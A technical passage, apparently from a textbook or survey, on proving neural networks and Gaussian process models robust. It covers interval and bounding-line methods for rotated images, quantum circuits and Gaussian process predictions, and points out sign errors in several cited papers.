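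A wave multiplied by a polynomial is hard to bound exactly, even in one variable. For example, the turning points of x sin x satisfy tan x = −x, which has no closed-form solution. On [0, π], the interval product rule gives an upper bound of 3.142, while the true maximum is about 1.820. Splitting the interval into four equal pieces lowers the bound to 2.356, and eight pieces give 2.177.

A bounding line does better here. This is a linear function that stays above, or below, a curve over a whole interval. Sine curves downwards throughout [0, π], so each of its tangents stays above it there. The tangent at x = 2 gives sin x ≤ 1.7416 − 0.4161x. Multiplying by x, which is never negative on this interval, gives

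x sin x ≤ 1.7416x − 0.4161x².

The right-hand side is a parabola with a maximum of 1.822, so a single tangent line gives a tighter bound than dividing the interval into eight pieces. The choice of tangent matters, because the tangent at the peak of sin x gives only sin x ≤ 1, which leads back to the bound of 3.142.

### Rotating an image by an unknown angle

A small perturbation box does not cover the images from a camera tilted by an unknown angle θ, but those images depend on only one number. To produce a rotated image, software takes each pixel of the new image, finds the point of the original that it came from and blends the brightness of the four pixels around that point. With the centre of the image as the origin, a pixel at (x, y) comes from the point

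u = x cos θ − y sin θ, v = x sin θ + y cos θ.

Each coordinate is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, which can be written as a single wave. This gives u = r cos(θ + φ) and v = r sin(θ + φ), where r is the pixel's distance from the centre and φ is its direction.

For the pixel at (5, 1) and angles from 0 to π/4, merging the sine and cosine terms gives the exact range [1, 4.243] for v, while bounding each term separately gives [0.707, 4.536]. Both methods give [2.828, 5] for u, because both of its terms fall as θ grows and so reach their extremes at the same angles.

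Exact bounds on the coordinates still do not give exact bounds on the brightness. The source point moves along an arc about 5.1 from the centre, but the box around that arc also contains the point (5, 4.243), which is 6.6 away; this is called the wrapping effect. Blending then multiplies quantities that depend on the same θ through u and v, which adds the dependency problem. Singh, Gehr and colleagues used intervals for these steps in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019), which gave the first proof that a network was robust to rotations.

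Later that year, *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepG, which treats the whole computation from angle to final brightness as one function and bounds it between two lines. In the paper's example, the pixel at (5, 1) has brightness 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at the sample angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. Of all the lines that do not exceed these samples, 1.07 − 0.9θ is the closest on average. It is not yet a sound lower bound, because at π/4 it gives 0.36, which is above the true brightness of 0.30. A branch-and-bound search shows that the line exceeds the true brightness by at most 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02, and lowering the line by that total gives the sound bound 0.97 − 0.9θ. The search uses intervals to bound how fast the brightness can change between the points it checks.

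An interval is the special case of two lines with zero slope. For this pixel, a constant lower bound cannot exceed 0.30, while the sloping one starts at 0.97. Sloping lines also link the pixels, because their bounds all depend on the same θ. A box of brightness intervals drops this link, so it includes images in which every pixel has turned by a different angle.

Balunovic and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each approach certified.

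| Data and transformation | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° either way | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° either way | 28.4 | 87.8 |

Their attack found no misclassified rotation for any of the MNIST images, so most of the interval method's failures there came from loose bounds.

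DeepG is slow, however. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, returned to intervals and built FGV, a verifier for graphics processors that certifies images 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier tools. It was fast enough to use during training, which nobody had done before for guarantees of this kind. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses a generative network to compute pixel ranges, and reports that they are about 40% narrower than DeepG's. The reliability of its guarantees depends on how accurately the network reproduces real rotations.

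*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduces Super-DeepG, the most direct successor to DeepG, developed with aircraft runway detection in mind. It keeps DeepG's lines but computes them without an iterative solver. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because a line that touches none could be raised. Super-DeepG therefore uses a formula to find the best slope through each sample and keeps the best line overall. It then corrects for overshoot on many equal pieces of the angle range at once. In the following table, certified accuracy is a percentage of all test images, and the third column gives the size of the pieces each method split the rotation range into.

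| Network and rotation | Method | Piece | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 6° | 86.0 | 48.38 |
| MNIST, ±30° | DeepG | 1° | 98.0 | 210.72 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 98.0 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | DeepG | 1° | 65.0 | 2,389.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65.0 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | 0.00002° | 23.0 | 44.40 |
| MNIST, ±30°, trained for FGV | FGV | 0.25° | 94.2 | 0.002 |
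| MNIST, ±30°, trained for FGV | Super-DeepG | 2° | 94.3 | 0.17 |

The 98% certified accuracy on MNIST equals the clean accuracy on the same images, so every correctly classified image was certified. Part of Super-DeepG's speedup over DeepG comes from hardware, because Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and DeepG ran on a CPU.

FGV stayed at 23% on CIFAR-10 even with ten million pieces. Finer splitting should keep helping in exact arithmetic, so rounding error is a likely cause. But on the MNIST network trained for FGV, it matches Super-DeepG and is about 85 times faster. As with ordinary pixel perturbations, training can make a network suitable for plain interval bounds.

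### Rotation angles in quantum circuits

Variational quantum circuits, which can serve as trainable classifiers, often take their input data as rotation angles. The state of one quantum bit, or qubit, consists of two complex numbers called amplitudes, whose squared sizes are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. If a qubit starts in the state that always gives 0, rotating it by x about one axis produces amplitudes of size cos(x/2) and sin(x/2), up to sign. *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits* (Assolini, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) bounds these amplitudes with intervals and carries the bounds through the rest of the circuit.

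One example from Assolini and colleagues adds a second rotation, by π/2 about the same axis. The amplitude for measuring 1 then has size (cos(x/2) + sin(x/2))/√2. For x within 0.5 of π/2 (the paper prints 0.2, but its results fit 0.5), the cosine and sine both lie in [0.51, 0.86]. Bounding them separately gives [0.722, 1.216] for the amplitude, although no amplitude can exceed 1. Combining them into a single sine gives sin(x/2 + π/4), whose exact range is [0.969, 1]. Assolini and colleagues instead cut off every interval at 1, which corrects the upper bound but leaves the lower bound at 0.722.

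They argue against rewriting the input rotations, citing a circuit with two inputs and two different axes. Interval arithmetic bounds the product cos(x/2) cos(y/2) in that circuit by [0.564, 0.660], which is exact because each variable occurs once. Rewriting the product as half the sum of cos((x + y)/2) and cos((x − y)/2) makes each variable occur twice and widens the bound to [0.548, 0.670]. This shows that a trigonometric identity can loosen a bound, but it is not evidence against merging, which removes repeated variables.

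Splitting helps here as well. For a two-qubit classifier with inputs 6.0 and 2.7, each uncertain by 0.5, a first calculation puts the probability of class 0 in [0.126, 0.640] and that of class 1 in [0.407, 1.221], so the intervals overlap. Multiplying the fixed rotations together before applying any interval rule narrows them to [0.165, 0.462] and [0.448, 1.108], which still overlap slightly. Splitting the first input's interval in half gives [0.176, 0.444] and [0.461, 1.04], which no longer overlap, so the circuit is certified to predict class 1 for every input in the box. In general the problem is NP-hard, since a circuit can encode a logical formula with angle 0 for false and π for true.

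Andrews, Kim and Mishra, in *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks*, use interval bounds to train quantum circuits. The data enter directly as amplitudes, and the rotation angles are trained weights that stay fixed while the bounds are computed. Each rotation is therefore multiplication by a known matrix, as in an ordinary network layer, and the bounds loosen because the result is enclosed in a new box after every layer. They compare intervals with affine arithmetic, which writes each amplitude as a linear function of the original uncertainties and so adds no looseness until the amplitudes are squared at the end.

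A four-qubit, two-layer circuit trained with interval arithmetic to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 had a clean accuracy of 96.36% and a certified accuracy of 95.37% at a radius of 0.001. With ten qubits, clean accuracy was 98.01% and accuracy under attack was 97.87%, but certified accuracy fell to 58.30%. The same ten-qubit design reached a certified accuracy of 93.29% with affine arithmetic. Each circuit was certified with the arithmetic used to train it, so the improvement reflects both better training and tighter bounds.

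## Gaussian process regression: bounding the posterior mean

Gaussian process regression predicts a quantity, such as the yield of a chemical reaction, at settings where nobody has measured it. The prediction is a sum with one term for each measurement. In the most common version, each term applies an exponential to a squared distance, and the term's exact range over a box is easy to find. Bounding the sum is harder, because all the terms depend on the same input and the dependency problem grows with the amount of data.

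### Kernels, data and the posterior mean

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) is the function that gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. The most common choice, the squared-exponential kernel, has this form in one dimension:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−θ(x − x′)²).

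The constant σ² sets the overall variance, and θ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. With both equal to 1, the covariance is 1 at distance 0, 0.368 at distance 1 and about 0.0001 at distance 3. A measurement therefore gives information mainly about the function's values at nearby inputs.

Suppose the data consist of inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ with measured outputs y₁, …, y_N, and the process has mean zero before it sees them. Conditioning on the data gives a new Gaussian process. Its mean, the posterior mean, is the prediction:

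μ(x) = α₁k(x, x⁽¹⁾) + … + α_N k(x, x⁽ᴺ⁾).

The weights α_i solve N linear equations, μ(x⁽ⁱ⁾) + s²α_i = y_i, where s² is the variance of the measurement noise. Without noise, the mean passes through every data point.

For example, take σ² = θ = 1 and suppose that noise-free measurements at x = 0 and x = 1 both give 1 + e⁻¹, about 1.368. Both weights are then 1, and the posterior mean is

μ(x) = e^(−x²) + e^(−(x−1)²).

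On [0, 1] the posterior mean rises from 1.368 at the ends to 1.558 in the middle, so its range is [1.368, 1.558]. Weights can be negative even when every measurement is positive. For example, measurements of 1 and 0.1 at the same two inputs give weights of 1.114 and −0.310.

### How far a prediction may move

A regression model has no class label to preserve, so the user has to decide how much change is acceptable. Patanè and colleagues call a Gaussian process δ-robust at an input x* within a box T if μ(x) differs from μ(x*) by at most δ for every x in T. Given sound bounds μ^L and μ^U on the mean over T, it is enough to check that

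max(μ(x*) − μ^L, μ^U − μ(x*)) ≤ δ.

For a model with several outputs, the change in the prediction can be bounded by taking the difference between each output's prediction and the farther of its lower and upper bounds, then applying a norm to the vector of differences. This can overstate the change, because the outputs need not reach their extremes at the same input.

The certificate holds with certainty, but it covers only one fixed function, the posterior mean. It does not show that the mean is close to the true quantity, and it ignores the posterior variance, which measures the model's uncertainty. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) accounted for this uncertainty by bounding the probability that a function drawn from the posterior changes by more than δ somewhere in the set. They used the Borell–TIS inequality,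 which bounds the probability that the maximum of a Gaussian process is far above the maximum's expected value.

The interval rules already give such a bound. On [0, 1], each of the two exponentials in the example has the exact range [0.368, 1], so their sum lies in [0.736, 2]. The sum never reaches 0.736, because that would require an input at distance 1 from both 0 and 1, and the interval contains no such point. For x* = 1/2 and ε = 1/2, these bounds allow the prediction to change by up to 0.822, but the largest change possible is 0.190.

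### Two lines for each kernel value

A tighter method adds the terms up before bounding them, which requires terms simple enough to add. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, bounded the mean as one step in certifying classifiers with the squared-exponential kernel. Patanè and colleagues extended the approach to regression and to many other kernels. They write the kernel as k(x, x′) = ψ(φ(x, x′)) and require three things, which together make up a bounded kernel decomposition:

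- φ is a sum of smooth functions, one for each coordinate.
- ψ is a smooth function of one number and switches between curving upwards and curving downwards only finitely many times.
- A function U gives an upper bound on c₁φ(x, x⁽¹⁾) + … + c_Nφ(x, x⁽ᴺ⁾) over the box, for any coefficients c = (c₁, …, c_N).

For the squared-exponential kernel, φ is the squared distance θ₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + θ_d(x_d − x′_d)², and ψ(φ) = σ²e^(−φ). A lower bound on the mean then takes four steps:

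1. For each training input, find the interval [φ^L, φ^U] that φ(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾) covers as x ranges over the box.
2. On that interval, find one bounding line a + bφ below ψ and another above it.
3. Multiply by the weight α_i, using the lower line if α_i is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
4. Add up the N lines and find the minimum of the result over the box.

For an upper bound, swap the two lines in step 3 and take the maximum in step 4.

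The lines in step 2 depend on how ψ curves. A curve that bends upwards, like e^(−φ), lies above each of its tangents and below the chord that joins its endpoints. The tangent at the midpoint φ^C = (φ^L + φ^U)/2 therefore serves as the lower line and the chord as the upper one. For a curve that bends downwards, the two swap roles. In the example both squared distances cover [0, 1], so both terms get the same lines:

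0.910 − 0.607φ ≤ e^(−φ) ≤ 1 − 0.632φ.

The tangent must pass through its point of contact, so its intercept is a = ψ(φ^C) − bφ^C. The preprint and the journal version both give ψ(φ^L) − bφ^L instead, which keeps the slope at the midpoint but moves the line up so that it passes through the left end of the curve. In this example, the line would be 1 − 0.607φ, which is above even the chord. The resulting "lower bound" on the mean would be 1.393, higher than the true minimum of 1.368.

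### One parabola per coordinate

Step 4 avoids most of the dependency problem. After step 3, the only part that varies with x is a weighted sum of squared distances, with coefficients c_i = α_i b_i. Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives, for coordinate j,

θ_j (A x_j² − 2B_j x_j + C_j), where A = Σ c_i, B_j = Σ c_i x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ and C_j = Σ c_i (x_j⁽ⁱ⁾)².

The sum is a single parabola in each coordinate, however many training points there are, so checking the endpoints and vertex in each coordinate gives its exact range.

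In the example, x² + (x − 1)² = 2x² − 2x + 1, which has the range [1/2, 1] on [0, 1]. Using unrounded coefficients, the bounds on the mean are

2 × 0.910 − 0.607 × 1 = 1.213 and 2 × 1 − 0.632 × 1/2 = 1.684.

The interval [1.213, 1.684] is a little over a third as wide as the one from the interval rules. All of the improvement comes from adding the parabolas before bounding them. Bounding the two squared distances separately would put their sum in [0, 2], and the same lines would then give [0.607, 2], which is wider than the interval from the interval rules.

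U bounds a sum from above, but the lower bound on the mean needs a minimum. The minimum of a sum with coefficients c is minus the maximum of the same sum with coefficients −c, so the correct term is −U(−c). The 2021 preprint prints +U(c) in its statement of the result, which would give 1.516 in the example, another false lower bound. Patanè and colleagues derive −U(−c) in the proof in the version they published in 2022.

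No other choice of lower lines would give a better lower bound than 1.213 over the whole interval. At x = 0 the squared distances are 0 and 1, and at x = 1 they are 1 and 0. The average of the bound at these two inputs is therefore the sum of the heights of the two lines at φ = 1/2. Neither line can be higher there than the curve, which is at 0.607, so the average, and hence the minimum over the interval, is at most 1.213.

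### Negative weights

If the noise-free measurements are 0.632 at x = 0 and −0.632 at x = 1, the weights are 1 and −1 and the mean is e^(−x²) − e^(−(x−1)²). A lower bound now needs the tangent for the first term and the chord for the second. Using the tangent for both would give −0.607, above the true minimum of −0.632.

With the right lines, the method gives [−0.697, 0.697]. The interval rules give the exact range, [−0.632, 0.632], because both terms fall as x goes from 0 to 1. The terms therefore reach their extremes at the same inputs, and bounding them separately doesn't widen the range. So linear bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds. Since both are sound, a program can compute both and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound, with little extra computation.

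### Other kernels

Several other kernels depend on the same squared distance, so only ψ changes and the parabolas stay the same. The rational quadratic kernel replaces the exponential with a negative power and is also convex in φ. The Matérn kernels, which suit rougher functions, multiply an exponential of the plain distance by a polynomial in it. One of them, (1 + √(3φ))e^(−√(3φ)), has slope −(3/2)e^(−√(3φ)) with respect to φ. This slope rises towards zero as φ grows, so the function is convex, and the tangent still bounds it from below and the chord from above.

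The periodic kernel suits quantities that repeat, such as temperature over the day. Its φ is the sum of θ_j sin²(p_j(x_j − x′_j)) over the coordinates, and its ψ is σ²e^(−φ/2). For this kernel, Patanè and colleagues find the maximum separately for each training point and add the results. They note that this sum overestimates the true maximum, though the error vanishes as the box shrinks.

The loss is avoidable, because within one coordinate all the waves share a frequency. Since sin²u = (1 − cos 2u)/2, the weighted sum for a coordinate with frequency p is

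Σ c_i sin²(p(x − x⁽ⁱ⁾)) = ½ Σ c_i − ½ Σ c_i cos(2px − 2px⁽ⁱ⁾).

The cosines on the right add up to a single wave, whose range is easy to compute exactly. Adding them takes one pass through the data, so the exact bound needs about as much computation as the loose one.

The difference can be large. For example, suppose the training inputs are 0 and π/2, both with weight 1, σ² = θ = p = 1, and x ranges over [0, π/2]. The two values of φ are then sin²x and cos²x, which always add to 1.

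| Method for the periodic example | Bound on the mean |
|---|---|
| Interval rules on each kernel value | [1.213, 2] |
| Lines, with each φ bounded separately | [1.168, 2] |
| Lines, with the waves merged | [1.558, 1.607] |
| Exact range | [1.558, 1.607] |

Even after merging, the bound is usually inexact because there are gaps between the lines and the curve. It is exact in this example because the tangents touch the curve at x = π/4, where the mean has its minimum, and the chords meet it at the ends of the interval, where the mean has its maximum.

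Spectral kernels are sums of products, each a squared-exponential factor times cos(w·(x − x′)). For the cosine factor, φ is the linear function w·(x − x′) and ψ is the cosine. A weighted sum of linear functions is again linear, so each coordinate goes to one end of its interval. (The constant in the printed formula lacks the coefficients c_i, which must multiply the training inputs.)

The cosine changes curvature, so a single tangent or chord may not be enough. On [0, π] it curves downwards up to π/2 and upwards afterwards. For the lower line, Patanè and colleagues take the chord of the first part and the tangent at the middle of the second part, and extend both across the whole interval. The lower line then runs from the lower of their two heights at the left end to the tangent's height at the right end. Here the chord starts at 1 and the tangent at 0.959, so the lower line is the tangent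 itself, 0.959 − 0.707φ. If the curvature changes more than once, they repeat the construction from left to right.

Their general spectral kernel, in which covariance does not depend only on x − x′, also includes factors such as cos(w·x) cos(w·x′). They again bound the sum over training points term by term. But every term is a multiple of the same cos(w·x), so adding up the coefficients first gives the exact range of the sum.

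For a sum of two kernels, they bound the mean under each kernel and add the bounds. This is sound but can be loose, since both parts depend on the same x. If both kernels use squared distances, adding their parabolas before taking the minimum removes that looseness. For a product of two kernels g and h with lower bounds g^L and h^L over the box, they use the fact that (g − g^L)(h − h^L) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives

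gh ≥ g^L h + h^L g − g^L h^L,

in which g and h no longer multiply each other, so the rules for sums apply. If h is a cosine, h^L may be negative, and the term h^L g then needs the upper line for g.

Spectral kernels can approximate any kernel as closely as one likes, but a certificate for the approximation carries over to the original model only if one also bounds the error that the replacement causes in the posterior mean.

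### Smaller boxes and the cost of splitting

If ψ has a second derivative of size at most M on an interval of width v, neither the chord nor the midpoint tangent is ever more than Mv²/8 away from it. Halving a small box roughly halves v and so cuts this error to about a quarter, while the error of plain intervals falls only by about half. For the example with two exponentials, splitting [0, 1] into equal pieces gives these bounds:

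| Pieces | Interval rules | Bounding lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.736, 2] | [1.213, 1.684] |
| 2 | [1.147, 1.779] | [1.327, 1.577] |
| 4 | [1.307, 1.718] | [1.357, 1.563] |
| Exact range | [1.368, 1.558] | [1.368, 1.558] |

At x* = 1/2, the bounding lines limit the prediction's movement to 0.345 without splitting and to 0.230 with two pieces, so one split is enough to certify δ = 0.25. The interval rules cannot certify it even with four pieces, because their bound is still 0.251.

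Patanè and colleagues prove that the bound on the mean converges to the true extremes as the box shrinks, provided U also converges. Their branch-and-bound search therefore ends after finitely many steps for any chosen tolerance. At each step, the search picks the box with the most promising bound and halves it along a randomly chosen coordinate.

A single bound on the mean needs no optimisation software. For the squared-exponential kernel with N training points and d coordinates, a realistic estimate for computing U is on the order of N × d operations, because the sums B_j involve every coordinate of every training input. Patanè and colleagues give a lower estimate, on the order of N + d. Even N × d is only 16,000 for 1,000 points and 16 coordinates. The splitting can take far longer, since the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of coordinates.

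One test of the method used a river water dataset with 1,060 records, 16 inputs and 14 outputs, and let each standardised input vary by 0.1. The predictions became more robust as the number of steps spent fitting the kernel's constants increased from 10 to 100. The test covered only one dataset and one type of kernel, so the trend may not be general.

### Many training points

Each training point adds an error proportional to the size of its weight. These errors are harmless when the weights are small, but training inputs that lie close together often have large weights of opposite sign. For example, noise-free measurements of 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.1 give weights of about 50.5 and −50.0. The two terms nearly cancel in the mean, but the errors of their bounding lines add up.

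Tang, Kudva and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *An Efficient Spatial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Global Optimization*. Their method, PALM-Mean, searches for the lowest point of a posterior mean over its whole domain. In each box, it bounds the larger terms more tightly. If a term can reach a size of at least 0.01 there, the method bounds it with a chain of short lines that follows the kernel closely. It gives all other terms constant bounds, computed from the nearest and farthest points of the box. Each of these terms is uncertain by at most 0.01, but a thousand of them could together be uncertain by 10, and only smaller boxes would reduce that.

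The simple formula for step 4 doesn't work with the chains, because which short line applies depends on x. The sum is no longer one parabola per coordinate, so an optimisation program has to find the minimum in every box. This is worthwhile if the tighter bounds avoid enough splitting. Tang and colleagues compared PALM-Mean with three general-purpose solvers on a model of a chemical reaction with four variables and 78 measurements, stopping when the gap between the bounds fell to about 0.1 or after 600 seconds.

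| Method | Boxes examined | Seconds | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALM-Mean, one core | 110 | 33.5 | 0.10 |
| SCIP | 66,222 | 106.9 | 0.10 |
| MAiNGO | 609,292 | 600 | 3.52 |
| BARON | 45,861 | 600 | 21.81 |

PALM-Mean took about 0.3 seconds per box and SCIP less than 0.002 seconds, but SCIP needed 600 times as many boxes. PALM-Mean's advantage grew with the amount of data. On a two-dimensional test function with many local minima, PALM-Mean solved every case with up to 1,500 training points within the time limit, while SCIP solved nearly all cases with up to 1,000 points and far fewer at 1,500.

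The comparison does not include the single-line bounds of Patanè and colleagues, so it does not show which method is faster for certifying robustness. A perturbation box is usually much smaller than the whole domain, so the squared distances vary little within it, and one line per training point may already give tight enough bounds.

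## Gaussian process classification: bounding class probabilities

A Gaussian process classifier uses a curve to turn the value of a hidden function into a probability. The prediction averages this probability over the values the function might take, so it depends on the posterior variance as well as the mean. The variance is much harder to bound over a box than the mean.

### From a hidden function to a probability

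With two classes, the model has one latent (hidden) function f and gives class 1 the probability Φ(λf(x)) at the input x. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at 0. The constant λ > 0 sets how steeply the probability rises with f(x). This choice is called the probit likelihood.

The data are labels instead of measured values of f, so the posterior distribution of f is no longer normal. Software approximates it with a normal distribution. The Laplace approximation centres this distribution on the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) adjusts the mean and variance to fit the posterior as a whole. Either method gives f(x) a mean μ(x) and a variance Σ(x), and all the guarantees below apply to this approximate model.

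The average probability then has a closed form. Let z be a standard normal variable independent of f(x). By definition, Φ(λf(x)) is the probability that z ≤ λf(x), or equivalently that z/λ − f(x) ≤ 0. The left-hand side is normal with mean −μ(x) and variance λ⁻² + Σ(x), so class 1 has the probability

π(x) = Φ(μ(x)/√(λ⁻² + Σ(x))).

A larger variance moves the probability towards 1/2 but never across it. With two classes and a threshold of 1/2, the sign of the mean therefore determines the decision, and a positive lower bound on the mean is enough to certify it. Ignoring the variance doesn't weaken the guarantee for this decision, although Patanè and colleagues criticise an earlier guarantee for two-class models because it considers only the mean.

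With two classes, the variance can affect the decision when the threshold is not 0.5. Suppose a spam filter deletes a message only if the probability of spam is at least 0.9. With λ = 1 and a mean of 2, the probability is 0.97 if the variance is 0.1 and 0.88 if it is 2, so the filter deletes the message only in the first case. With three or more classes, the variance can change even the most probable class. For example, suppose there are three classes with one latent function each, where the first function has mean −0.5 and variance 100 and the other two are 0 with certainty. Under the usual softmax likelihood, the first class has a probability of about 0.45 and the other two about 0.27 each, although the first mean is the lowest.

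### Bounding the variance

Write r₁, …, r_N for the kernel values k(x, x⁽¹⁾), …, k(x, x⁽ᴺ⁾). The posterior variance is the prior variance σ² minus a quadratic in these values, with coefficients that form a fixed matrix S. For the regression example with noise-free measurements at 0 and 1 and σ² = θ = 1, it is

Σ(x) = 1 − (r₁² + r₂² − 0.736r₁r₂)/0.865.

On [0, 1] this posterior variance is 0 at both ends and 0.113 in the middle. The interval rules bound each kernel value within [0.368, 1] and, from these, the variance within [−1.20, 1.54]. This is looser than the bound available without any calculation, since a posterior variance always lies between 0 and the prior variance, here 1.

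For an upper bound on the variance, one needs the minimum of the quadratic. S is positive semi-definite, which makes the quadratic convex in the r's, but each r_i is a complicated function of x. Patanè and colleagues treat x, the squared distances φ_i and the kernel values r_i as separate unknowns and connect them by linear inequalities:

- r_i lies between the two bounding lines a + bφ_i from the bound on the mean.
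- φ_i is a sum of one-coordinate terms, each of which lies between two lines in x_j.

Every true combination of x, φ_i and r_i satisfies these inequalities, so the minimum over all the combinations they allow cannot exceed the true minimum. Minimising a convex quadratic under linear inequalities is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves to the global optimum. (The 2021 preprint prints the lower inequality with the wrong sign on r_i. In the example, no kernel value could satisfy it.)

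In the example, the programme gives an upper bound of 0.462, about four times the true maximum. Much of the looseness comes from replacing the parabolas x² and (x − 1)² with lines. At x = 1/2 both squared distances are 1/4, but the inequalities allow both to be 1/2. Splitting [0, 1] in half shortens the lines and lowers the bound to 0.189.

A lower bound on the variance requires the maximum of the same convex quadratic (equivalently, the minimum of a concave one), which is NP-hard to find in general. Patanè and colleagues settle for a sound bound in three steps:

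1. Rotate the variables along the eigenvectors of S, so that the quadratic becomes a weighted sum of squares with no products between different variables.
2. Find the range of each rotated variable by solving two linear programmes, one for its minimum and one for its maximum.
3. Replace each square with the chord over its range, which lies above it, and maximise the resulting linear function with one more linear programme.

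With N training points, this takes 2N + 1 linear programmes. In the example, the rotated variables are (r₁ + r₂)/√2 and (r₁ − r₂)/√2, and five linear programmes give a lower bound of about −0.35. Zero is a better bound and is exact here. The chords become useful only on smaller boxes, where the ranges are short.

### Which variance is the worst case

Suppose the mean lies in [μ^L, μ^U] and the variance in [Σ^L, Σ^U] throughout the box. The probability increases with the mean. A larger variance moves the probability towards 1/2, which lowers it if the mean is positive and raises it if the mean is negative. The lowest probability therefore uses μ^L, with Σ^U if μ^L is positive and Σ^L if it is negative. The highest probability uses μ^U, with Σ^L if μ^U is positive and Σ^U if it is negative.

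For example, let μ lie in [0.2, 0.8] and Σ in [0.1, 0.5], with λ = 1. Then

Φ(0.2/√1.5) = Φ(0.163) = 0.565 and Φ(0.8/√1.1) = Φ(0.763) = 0.777.

The probability of class 1 stays between 0.565 and 0.777, so the model predicts class 1 everywhere in the box. If μ^L were −0.2 instead, the correct lower bound would be Φ(−0.2/√1.1) = 0.424. Using the largest variance again would give 0.435, which is unsound.

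The interval rule for division would give the same choice of variance. Since μ and Σ each occur once in the formula, plain interval propagation returns the exact range over all pairs of mean and variance in the two intervals. The bounds are still somewhat loose because μ and Σ depend on the same x.

The other common curve is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The average then has no closed form, but Patanè and colleagues prove that its extremes occur at the same combinations of mean and variance. Each bound therefore requires numerically evaluating a one-dimensional integral at one known point. For the intervals above, the probability lies in about [0.54, 0.69].

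### More than two classes

With m classes, the model has m latent functions, and the softmax likelihood gives class i the probability e^(f_i)/(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_m)). Patanè and colleagues divide the space of latent values into boxes. Within each box, the softmax probability of class i rises with f_i and falls with every other latent value, so its minimum is at the corner where f_i is lowest and the others are highest. They multiply this minimum by a lower bound on the probability that the latent values fall in that box, and add up the products to get a lower bound on the class probability. Replacing the minima with maxima, and the lower bounds with upper bounds, gives the upper bound.

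The probability of falling in a latent box is hard to bound directly, because the latent values are correlated. It can be written as a product of one-dimensional probabilities: that f_m lies in its interval, that f_(m−1) lies in its own interval given f_m, and so on. Conditioning one normal variable on others changes its mean and variance. With two latent functions, the conditional variance of the first is

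Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂²/Σ₂₂.

Plain interval propagation enters here. The entries of the mean vector and covariance matrix have known intervals, and Patanè and colleagues carry these through the formulas for the conditional mean and variance. If Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ lie in [0.4, 0.5] and Σ₁₂ lies in [0.1, 0.2], the conditional variance lies in [0.3, 0.48]. Each entry occurs once, so this is the exact range for independently varying entries. With three latent functions, the formula contains the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix, in which entries recur, and the dependency problem returns. If the interval for the determinant includes zero, the division rule gives no bound at all until the input box shrinks. (Both the 2020 and the 2021 papers print a minus sign before the correction term in the conditional mean, where the standard formula has a plus.)

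The final test is the same as the one for neural network scores, except that it uses bounds on probabilities. It can fail for a robust model for the same reason.

### Searching the box

Branch and bound tightens the result, as it did for the posterior mean. To find the minimum probability over T, the algorithm bounds the mean and variance on each box and uses them to compute a lower bound on the probability. It also evaluates the model at the points where the mean and variance bounds reached their optima, and the lowest probability found is an upper bound on the minimum. The search stops when the lower and upper bounds on the minimum differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

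The search can stop earlier if the only question is whether T contains an adversarial example. With two classes, a lower bound above 1/2 on the predicted class's probability proves that T contains none, and any evaluated point where that probability is below 1/2 is an adversarial example. The search can remain undecided only when the true minimum probability is within the tolerance of 1/2.

Patanè and colleagues prove that this search, too, ends after finitely many steps for any positive tolerance, because the variance bounds also approach the true extremes as the boxes shrink. The number of input boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of varying coordinates. With several classes, the number of latent boxes also grows like 1/ε^m, where m is the number of classes and ε is the tolerance, so three classes at a tolerance of 0.01 require roughly a million.

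Each box also takes a lot of computation. The quadratic programme has d + 2N + Nd variables for d varying coordinates, and the time to solve it grows with the cube of that number. With 1,000 training points and ten varying pixels, there are 12,010 variables. Varying all 196 pixels of a 14 × 14 image would raise this to 198,196 and multiply the solving time by about 4,500. The lower bound on the variance adds 2,001 linear programmes. When μ^L is positive, these can be skipped for the minimum probability, which then depends on only the upper of the two variance bounds.

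Blaas and colleagues timed the search on a laptop, using 50 images of threes and eights. With a tolerance of 0.025 and a radius of 0.25, the average time rose from under 5 seconds for a few pixels to almost 250 seconds for the largest sets of up to ten pixels. At a radius of 0.125, the search took only a few seconds for ten pixels.

### Experiments on a handful of pixels

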